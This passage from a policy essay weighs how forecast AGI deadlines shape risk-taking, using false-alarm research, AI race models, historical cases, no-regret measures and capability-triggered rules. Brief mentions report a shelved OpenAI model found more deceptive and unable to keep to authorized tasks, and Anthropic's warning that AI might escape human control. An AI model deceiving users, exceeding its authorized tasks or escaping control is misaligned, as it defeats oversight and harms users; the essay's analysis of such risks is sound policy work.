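Climate campaigners have used deadlines for much longer. In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In the scenarios that achieved this with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent from 2010 to 2030. Newspapers and campaigners soon turned this into a warning that the world had twelve years left.

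In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, a 2019 commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, Shinichiro Asayama, Rob Bellamy and colleagues criticized the change. The year 2030 came from model scenarios for meeting a temperature target, not from a sudden shift in the climate expected on that date, and cutting emissions will still help afterward. The researchers feared that if 2030 passed without an obvious catastrophe, people would grow cynical about the science, while those who had believed the deadline might decide it was too late to act. A sense of emergency could also make drastic measures look acceptable. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly.

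Their argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will react, and 2030 has not arrived. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck studied earlier deadlines in *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (2021), using 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61 percent) had expired, and none of those had come true. About 43 percent of the predictions were stated without any uncertainty about the date.

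Climate predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away. Some forecasters announced a new date when the old one passed. Armstrong and Sotala found much the same pattern in predictions of human-level AI, which people most often expected in 16 to 25 years.

The perfect record of failure is less damning than it looks because, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, nobody would be left to count an apocalyptic forecast that came true. This applies to forecasts that AI will kill everyone, but not to forecasts of AGI, since many people would presumably survive its arrival. The count also doesn't measure whether the failures reduced anyone's trust. Rode and Fischbeck think repeated failures make people less willing to listen, which is a reasonable guess that others have tested elsewhere.

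### How much does crying wolf cost?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then called off the threat. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he reported that the next threat frightened them less. A laboratory experiment is very different from public policy, but researchers have since looked for the same effect in weather warnings, where false alarms are common.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Frequent false alarms made people somewhat less willing to follow a computer's advice, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Showing the probability of a freeze helped more, improving both compliance and the quality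 of decisions.

In 1996, officials in South Carolina told people on the coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and, two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for Fran.

However, people may not know what influenced them. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter avoided this problem in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) by comparing deaths and injuries across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths, though these places may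 differ in other ways that the study missed.

False alarms therefore seem to reduce trust without eliminating it. The hurricane study supports the view that the "cry wolf" effect is small, but the tornado study shows that even a partial loss of trust can lead to deaths.

### From weather to AI

Someone in Oklahoma may hear a dozen tornado warnings in a few years and learn each outcome within the hour. A minister hears an eighteen-month AI deadline perhaps once or twice before she moves to another job, so she has less chance to become numb to such warnings. But her opponents can look up the old ones, and a website already collects incorrect AI predictions.

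An AGI deadline also differs from a tornado warning because the danger can remain after the date passes. When a tornado misses a town, that danger is over, and the next warning concerns a new storm. If AGI doesn't arrive by June 2028, it may still arrive in 2029. A missed AI deadline often means the forecast was too early, so it is a mistake to conclude from the miss alone that AGI isn't coming.

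A run of missed dates is even compatible with a perfectly good forecast. Take a forecaster with a five-year median and a constant chance of arrival, who gives a 19 percent chance of AGI in any eighteen months that begin without it. Suppose she warns the government at the start of each such period. The chance that three warnings in a row expire is

0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.53

so this will happen more often than not even if her forecast is exactly right. A government that heard "19 percent" should be only slightly less worried after four and a half years. A government that heard "eighteen months left" will think she has been wrong three times. This is the practical value of LeClerc and Joslyn's finding about probabilities, if it holds for ministers as well as for volunteers salting imaginary roads.

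Forecasters can't excuse every missed date as "only a delay." If an event is sixty years late, the original forecast was probably wrong from the start. Someone who replaces each expired deadline with another eighteen months should lose credibility, as did the climate forecasters who kept renewing their dates.

Asayama and colleagues' main objection to deadlines applies well to liability rules, which, like emissions cuts, are useful whenever they start. It applies poorly to measures that work only if they start before the technology reaches a certain point, such as licenses for training dangerous models, although nobody knows exactly where that point is.

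So far, expired AI deadlines have done little visible harm. Anthropic's ran out in April 2026, and by September Congress was paying more attention to AI risk than before. Transformer's 2025 article noted an earlier wave of concern in spring 2023, and senators who heard warnings of doomsday in December 2023 were willing to hear them again in 2026. Without the July attack, however, legislators might have been much less forgiving of the old warnings.

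### If the harm never comes

A precaution should be judged by what people knew when they took it. Critics of failed warnings often say the precautions were foolish because no disaster happened. The usual reply is that people don't regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down.

The reply can be made more exact. Suppose a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a loss of L, which otherwise happens with probability p. Taking it is worthwhile on average when

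p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a disaster would cause a loss twenty times the cost of preventing it, a government should act whenever the chance of disaster is above 5 percent. About nineteen in twenty warnings just above that line will be false alarms, but acting on all of them is still the right policy. Insisting on few false alarms would therefore mean ignoring many real dangers.

A warning that leads people to prevent a problem can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing the millennium bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. Very little broke on January 1, 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary.

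This defense supports the precaution better than it supports the forecast. If an advocate told Parliament that there was a 10 percent chance of disaster, eighteen months without one was the likely outcome by her own estimate. But if she said that disaster was certain, she was wrong, even if the law she wanted was a good one. The defense also doesn't support a claim that no outcome could refute, like Anthropic's about the closing window.

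Precautions sometimes produce evidence of what they achieved. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to software makers, those companies could list the flaws they repaired, and outsiders could check how serious the flaws were. A law requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, including near misses, would create a similar record. If several years of honest reports showed no incidents or near misses, legislators would have a good reason to relax the rules, whatever date anyone had predicted for AGI.

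## Do short deadlines lead people to take greater risks?

Some responses to a short deadline are dangerous in themselves. A company may release a model before fully testing it, and a country may start a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. By contrast, a government that prepares for a disaster that never comes usually loses only what it spent on preparing.

They may do this because a near date can make waiting expensive. Suppose a company has built a very powerful model and thinks that releasing it now carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. Six months of safety work would cut that to 5 percent. If a rival releases a similar model during those months, however, the company gets nothing. Count the prize as 1, and count disaster and defeat as 0. Releasing now is then worth 0.90, and waiting is worth

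0.95 × (1 − c)

where c is the chance that the rival finishes within the six months. Waiting is better only if c is below about 5 percent.

We again assume that the rival's chance of arriving stays constant over time. If the rival's median is ten years away, c is about 3 percent and the company should wait. If the median is eighteen months away, c is 21 percent and waiting is worth only 0.75, so the company will release the model at once and accept twice the risk, although the model is no safer than in the ten-year case.

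Short deadlines lead people to take greater risks only if they expect to lose something by waiting. A company with no rivals could be a year from AGI and still spend an extra six months on safety. But even without rivals, a delay can mean losing the chance to build it. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, which a pause would probably end and which would be hard to restart. The writer would therefore go ahead with superintelligence now, believing that never having it would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's survival.

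### Windows between states

Stephen Van Evera's book *Causes of War* (1999) applies similar reasoning to countries. A country whose military advantage is fading has a window of opportunity, and one that expects to become easier to attack faces a window of vulnerability. Either may prefer to fight now rather than later. Even if nobody attacks, leaders may rush their diplomacy and put little trust in agreements that a stronger rival could later break. Japan in 1941 is a standard example. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and was building a much larger navy, so Japan's leaders expected their position to get worse every month.

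In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic predicts transformative AI by 2028 and describes two ways that year could look. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is faster to use them in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic thinks policymakers' choices in 2026 will determine which one happens.

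In the paper, Anthropic argues that a large lead would be safer than a close race, which would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also objects to the word "race," because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. But if there is no finish line, it is harder to see why the next two years should be decisive. Anthropic answers that leads grow because more computing power lets a company discover better algorithms, and better AI then helps to build its successors.

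If Chinese leaders also believe this, they have a reason to hurry. An American lead that grows every year makes China more vulnerable, and China could respond by spending more on chips, stealing American models or skipping safety tests. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might do so once the United States has it, but the years spent building it could be the most dangerous.

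States often pass up such windows. Richard Ned Lebow's 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* found that the theory was a poor guide to when leaders go to war. Germany had an excellent chance to defeat France in 1905, when a lost war with Japan and a revolution had crippled France's ally Russia, but it kept the peace until 1914, when Russia was much stronger. Van Evera's side can reply that some German generals wanted war in 1914 because they expected Russia to be even stronger by 1917. Fear of decline may move leaders more than a good chance of winning does, and in the contest over AI, China has more reason for that fear.

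Given Lebow's finding, a war over AI seems less likely than the theory of windows alone would suggest. The finding is less reassuring about smaller risks, because a leader who would never start a war might still waive a safety rule to finish a data center or a model sooner.

### Chip controls as a bet on the date

Export controls may help the United States more if transformative AI comes soon. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling and close a loophole that let Chinese companies use American chips in foreign data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, in November 2026 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

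The political scientist Jeff Ding objects to the paper's dates in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He says he has been hearing that AGI is two years away since he started working on AI governance in 2017. Export controls encourage China to develop its own advanced chips and push suppliers to reorganize to avoid the effects of later controls. These drawbacks build up over time. If AI has little effect on national power for a decade, they matter more and the benefits shrink.

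Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the controls hold Chinese companies back for eight years, after which China makes enough good chips of its own. The controls give the United States the lead it wanted only if transformative AI arrives in that time. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, that has a 94 percent probability with a two-year median, but only 31 percent with a fifteen-year median. If AI arrives later, the United States will have lost a large market and its hold over China's chip supply. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has himself worried about policies that make sense on only one timeline.

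Ding's argument is partly about how fast people adopt AI once it exists, so evidence that AGI is near doesn't fully answer it. He has studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. Cyberattack and defense may be an exception, because people can use AI for them without first rebuilding factories. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

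Believing in a short timeline doesn't commit anyone to confronting China. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI becoming more competent than any human expert, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent. According to Patel, they agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a safe outcome will require a global treaty. That position depends less on the date than on whether one country could make superintelligence safe by itself.

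### A race without a clock

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition makes developers take risks. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

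A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose e is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which both teams know. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4, and the other team can win by choosing a level just below 0.2. The other team prefers the resulting chance of success, nearly 20 percent, to losing, so the leader has to cut its own precautions. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, it scores 0.6, which the other team could match only by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

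In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. If the lead in the example shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1 and nobody can predict how capable each team will be.

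| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

AI teams are safest when they don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team without this information has to choose a level of safety that suits the average case, while a team that knows it has a close rival will cut its precautions. Published comparisons of AI companies may therefore make development less safe, though regulators need much of the same information.

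In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to study a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner donates half the prize to causes that all the companies value as highly as their own success, effective enmity falls by half. In the two-team example with e = 1, that cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 percent. But the promise only works if the companies believe the winner will pay, and a company with such a powerful AI might be able to resist any court that tried to enforce it.

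The model has no arrival date. The teams choose their precautions once, and the chance of disaster is the same whether the winner finishes in eighteen months or thirty years. The model therefore shows what happens when rivals are close to each other, but not whether they take greater risks when AGI is near.

A short deadline could still make the race more dangerous by raising e or lowering μ. People who think the first AGI will settle everything may see losing as a greater disaster, which raises e. When little time remains, skipping a three-month test may also do more to decide who wins, which amounts to a lower μ. But the model provides no evidence that deadlines have either effect.

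In ChinAI, Ding questions whether a large American lead would be safer, quoting this model's finding that extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot. But that finding holds only if each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, and it concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. American and Chinese companies can compare their models on public benchmarks, so the version in which teams know each other's capabilities seems closer to reality. In that version a larger lead makes the winner more careful, as Anthropic says, though real companies might use the lead to go faster instead.

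### Putting the race on a calendar

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which teams must complete a fixed number of development rounds, and those that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback. Suppose a company earns 1 in each round from its ordinary business and the final prize is 100. The prize is worth ten times the company's ordinary earnings over a race of ten rounds, but only a tenth of them over a race of a thousand. A shorter race therefore makes winning more important relative to the company's ordinary business, and makes cutting corners more tempting.

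In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so a taste for risk can't fully explain their choices. But the finding is about players' positions in the race rather than deadlines, and people risking points in a game may be less careful than people risking a company.

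In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among customers, safety and research that makes AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule made them all spend the same share of their computing power on capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

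The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model adds an estimate of how much another month must reduce the danger before a company will wait. At racing speed, one more month would reduce the total hazard, a running sum of the danger, by 0.083, which is just enough for a company to wait. Without the contest for first place, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough, about a tenth as much. But Gan set the strength of the contest to make companies race at the assumed speed, so the model doesn't measure how strongly real companies feel the pressure.

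Gan also tried shorter races and found that when the full-speed period is less than about 13 months and the contest is as intense as before, the companies race even faster. This gives some support to the idea that a near deadline itself encourages risk. But in the model, racing also shortens the period, from 69 months to 18. So when a company cites a short timeline as a reason to hurry, the timeline may be short because the company is already hurrying.

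Haste is dangerous even if no company cuts its safety budget. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, companies that race spend less time at each level of capability. Safety researchers have less time to study each generation of models before the next arrives, so they have probably learned less by the time AI reaches a given level.

### Advocates who bet on one year

Advocates mostly risk their time and reputations. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) of METR expects AI to automate much of AI research during 2027. If the leading company hasn't solved alignment by then, he thinks there is a substantial chance that only a pause or drastic slowdown within the next six to 12 months could prevent a catastrophe. METR's assessment of Anthropic did the most to shorten his forecast. In *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, Faisal (2026)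 reports that Jurkovic wrote an open letter to his family at Thanksgiving, telling them that without a substantial slowdown, the chance that humanity is destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 is similar to a coin toss.

Jurkovic believes that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that are unlikely to pay off in time. He wants them to switch to one of three campaigns:

- persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement;
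- lobbying California for a law or executive order that imposes a slowdown;
- lobbying Congress or the president, but only if an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face happens within six months.

Technical experts outside the companies would prepare for a pause by measuring AI progress and investigating incidents. He would keep some people working on alignment in case superintelligence comes soon anyway.

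By this standard, an advocate should stop training future officials, negotiating a treaty that needs five years, and preparing a bill for the Congress after next. If AGI arrives in 2035, people will wish someone had continued those projects. Companies that were told in 2026 that only a pause within a year could save humanity may also be less willing to listen in 2028.

Even the recommended campaigns may be too slow. Moses (2026) looked into state politics for *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* after reading Jurkovic's estimate that only 15 people work full-time on state AI safety legislation. New California laws usually take effect the January after they are enacted, so to meet a deadline of six to 12 months, advocates would need a two-thirds vote for an urgent bill, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers.

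Jurkovic's changing dates show how disruptive it could be to follow a forecast closely. In December 2024, when his median for AGI was the end of 2027, he advised readers of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* to "speedrun everything" and to discount work that would be useful only if AGI were further away. His median has since moved two years later and then back. A reader who replanned each time would have dropped long-term projects, resumed them in February 2026 and dropped them again nine months later.

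His advice makes more sense for a few people than for everyone. If only 15 people work on California, another 15 would double the effort, and their absence would hardly affect the rest of the field. Better measurements of AI progress would also be useful no matter when AGI comes. But it would be a serious mistake for most advocates to move at once.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggests that advocates limit the damage by agreeing in advance to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in June 2025. This would work like a stop-loss order, which automatically sells an investor's shares if their price falls too far. The test is vague, as Valentine admits, and AI has already changed a great deal since June 2025.

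### The bomb that Germany wasn't building

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a useful test because its original deadline proved false before the work was finished. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. When the project began in 1942, many of its scientists thought Germany was ahead.

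They took risks to catch up. That December, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago, in the middle of a large city. The project's leaders had planned to use a site in a forest outside Chicago, but a labor dispute delayed construction there and they didn't want to wait. The government also built enormous factories for two bomb materials before anyone knew whether either would work.

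German officials, by contrast, decided in 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready soon enough to affect the war, and they kept their research small. The United States thought the bomb was near and hurried. This difference fits the theory, though the United States also had much more money and no enemy bombers overhead.

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. If fear of Germany had been the only reason for haste, the project should have slowed down. Almost everyone stayed at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left around the end of the year because his reason for working on the bomb was gone.

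The Manhattan Project had a new deadline by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945. President Truman was to meet Stalin at Potsdam in July, and American leaders wanted the first bomb tested by then. They tested it on July 16 despite a forecast of storms, and fallout reached people in New Mexico whom nobody had warned.

There were also better reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people, and the government had spent nearly two billion dollars. So the case can't prove that a false deadline kept the project going, but it does suggest that correcting a forecast may not undo the haste it caused. If Chinese companies turned out to be five years behind, American companies would still be competing with each other and would still have investors to repay.

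### When a near date makes people careful

A short deadline can make people more cautious if they fear what they are building more than they fear their rivals. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

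OpenAI had close rivals and thought AI might fully automate its research within eighteen months. On the simple calculation at the start of this section, it should have hurried. Its restraint is evidence against the view that races automatically make companies hurry, but the evidence is limited. The gap was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for restraint, because a model that deceives its users is a bad product. And a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally.

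Others have used short timelines to ask the whole industry to slow down. In their September 2026 statement, the state legislators cited the urgency of the situation and called for a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Anthropic had already raised the idea on June 4, three weeks after its paper on 2028. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a report in which the company warned that AI might escape human control, perhaps in about two years. Anthropic thought slowing down would probably be good if several leading laboratories, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions and could check on each other.

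In less than a month, Anthropic used roughly the same timeline to argue both for a bigger lead over China and for a joint slowdown. Goldstein notes that the word "China" never appears in the June report. In May, Anthropic had argued that talks with China would go best from a position of strength. But a country that is 12 to 24 months behind has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it that far behind.

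In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less safety than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Any agreement that did would need inspections, and Goldstein quotes Anthropic as saying that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long."

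Measures designed in a hurry could also be dangerous. At a New York Times DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). That seems exaggerated for training runs that need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, but the objection would be more serious if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on much less hardware. A government that thinks it has eighteen months rather than ten years may ask for every power at once instead of first trying limited inspections to see whether they work.

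## How can policy be made when the date is uncertain?

A government has to decide what to do about AGI before it can know whether AGI is eighteen months or twenty years away. It can focus on the date where its effort would do the most good, spread its effort over many possible dates, or choose measures that don't depend on the date.

### Betting on the date where effort counts most

Someone who thinks AGI will probably come after 2035 may still do best to prepare for 2027, if the work would achieve much more in that case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean how much good an effort does if a particular timeline is correct. To compare two projects, a planner multiplies each one's leverage by the probability of its timeline.

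Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AGI comes early and an 80 percent chance that it comes late. One project does an amount of good E, but only if AGI is early. Another does an amount G, but only if AGI is late. The first is the better choice when

0.2 × E > 0.8 × G, or E > 4 × G

The early project therefore has to do more than four times as much good as the second. If the chance of early arrival were 10 percent instead of 20, it would have to do more than nine times as much. If the chance were 20 percent but the second project would help on either timeline, the early project would have to do more than five times as much good.

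An early project could pass this test. Few people are preparing for an early date, and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher if AGI comes soon, so there is more risk to remove. People in AI safety also know the staff of today's leading companies, and may have much less influence if governments or Chinese companies take over from them.

But a later date gives money, staff and knowledge time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports a lot of AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, which could cancel most of the advantage of preparing for the early date.

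Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, a consideration people usually leave out. In its note, Mia and Will, who wrote it, each estimated the value of that future if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated 2035 highest, with Mia putting it about 30 percent above 2027 and Will 50 percent above. They feared that a very early date would let a handful of people seize power, and that a very late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. If they are right and the late date in the example is 2035, the early project has to reduce the risk of takeover by five to six times as much, rather than four.

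These numbers are very uncertain. Mia's estimates of the future's value are three to five times as high as Will's, and they admit that repeating the exercise on another day could rank the short timeline first. They tentatively advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work now to favor early dates, and funders to favor dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. A legislature is in both positions, because it is slow to spend money but can grant an emergency power in a single vote.

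Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this way of choosing policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but nobody can do either for AI catastrophe. Estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

That is a good reason to distrust any single figure. It matters less for a break-even calculation, which depends only on whether the probability is above some threshold. If a measure for early AGI would do twenty times as much good as the alternative, it is the better choice at any probability above about 5 percent, so people who say 10 percent and 50 percent can agree on it. If it would do only four times as much good, the threshold falls between their estimates and they can't agree.

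### Planning for the whole range

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that because well-informed experts still disagree, everyone should hold "broad timelines," with probability spread over decades, and plan for that whole range rather than bet on one date. He worries that a minister who hears that experts are uncertain will choose the date she prefers. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

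Ord wants governments to give early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. But he worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against early AGI and started betting on it, neglecting work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

His example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI.

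The 80 percent depends heavily on Ord's late median. If the chance of arrival is constant from year to year, a five-year project keeps 50 percent of its value with a five-year median and only 18 percent with a two-year median. Someone who gives all three medians equal weight should count about half the project's value. A slow project would then have to be roughly twice as good as a fast one, a demanding test that many slow projects could still pass.

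Measures that take years to have an effect also have to work in a world that has changed in the meantime. Ord notes that by 2035 today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, China may have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry in response to export controls, and unemployment may be in double digits. A law written around the companies and training methods of 2026 would suit that world poorly. An agency that can rewrite its own rules, like the office New York is setting up, is more likely to remain useful.

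One commenter on the Forethought essay accepted the broad range of dates but thought most people should still focus on early ones. Commenters disagreed about whether focusing on early dates does much harm if AGI arrives late. One pointed out that Anthropic and others have used a near date to justify building more powerful AI.

This objection is much stronger against companies than against governments. A legislature can give a minister the power to halt a dangerous model next month, start audits in eighteen months and train inspectors who will be fully useful in five years. None of these measures brings AGI closer, and the first does very little harm if nobody uses it.

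### Measures nobody would regret

Some measures are worth taking whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2040. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, the March 24 issue of his newsletter, called these "no regret" actions. Jack Clark listed four that he had been advocating:

- building up outside organizations that measure and test AI;
- having governments monitor AI's effects on the economy;
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation;
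- improving security at the leading AI companies.

The third doesn't really belong on the list, because more chips and electricity let companies train larger models sooner. Someone who expects AGI to arrive before anyone can control it might regret that very much. Measurement is a better example because it is cheap and produces evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Clark wrote that the actions on this list would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He considered three stronger actions that people might regret if AGI came late. Extreme security would make life miserable for a company's staff and slow their work, and companies might later abandon it. Mandatory testing by outsiders before a model's release would be costly and could provoke a political backlash, as California's failed 2024 bill had done. Publicizing a specific way AI could be misused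 might persuade policymakers, but it could also give criminals the idea, and if the misuse never happened, people would take the next warning less seriously. Clark left the choice open and asked for a wider discussion.

Fifteen months later, Clark's own company was asking for mandatory testing, and by December 2026 Congress had three serious bills before it that would set up a testing regime. A measure can move from one list to the other quite quickly as evidence comes in. This is awkward for a government that waits, because the testing regime will take just as long to build after everyone agrees on it.

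The government can shorten the delay by starting early on the cheap part of a measure it might later regret. It can hire evaluators, write draft standards and run voluntary tests without yet giving anyone the power to block a model. If AGI turns out to be decades away, the government will have wasted some money on salaries.

### Rules that wait for a capability

A law's requirements can take effect when an AI model reaches a certain capability instead of on a set date. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, explains the idea: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company must delay the model if they aren't ready. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both accept such a rule, because the second group expects the rule to require little beyond testing.

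Karnofsky works through an example about weapons, which has four parts:

1. The tripwire is a capability that makes new safeguards necessary. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
2. Tests show how close a model is to the tripwire. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build the weapon with and without the AI, so testers have to settle for safe substitutes. They also have to try hard to get the model's best performance, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.
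3. A buffer makes the rule take effect when the tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.
4. The response says what the company must do. It may release the model only in a form from which a determined user reliably fails to get the advice, and it must store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

He later outlined six capabilities that might deserve this treatment, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

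The size of the buffer depends on the lead time. If a capability doubles every D months and the safeguards take L months to put in place, legislators have to set the trigger at

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a government that needed eighteen months to respond would have to start when AI reached one fourteenth of the dangerous level. If it could respond within a month, it could wait until AI reached 86 percent of that level.

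So a trigger doesn't get rid of the lead time. A government that needs eighteen months to act must set the trigger so low that it catches many harmless models, and companies will complain about every one. It would do better to finish the slow work beforehand and make only the final order depend on the trigger. The draft SAFE AI Act gets this order wrong by putting the power to halt models first and most of the slow work after what Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait."

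The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If automated research halved the doubling time, the trigger would have to be set at about one two-hundredth of the dangerous level to give eighteen months of lead time. Triggers are therefore least reliable in the runaway case that most worries Paul Christiano.

#### When the test stops working

A law can be written to take effect when an AI model reaches a set score on a test, but a test stops distinguishing between models once they score near its maximum. Understanding AI gives the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly would score only about 93 percent. A law with a threshold of 95 percent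 might therefore never take effect, and a law with a threshold of 90 percent would treat GPT-4.1 and a far more powerful model alike.

The problem is worse for dangerous capabilities, because most practical tests are easier than the real task. A low score is good evidence that a model can't help make a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it can. Once models pass, a regulator can learn little more from the test. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4 and turned on its stronger safeguards anyway. A law could require such safeguards whenever tests can no longer rule out the danger.

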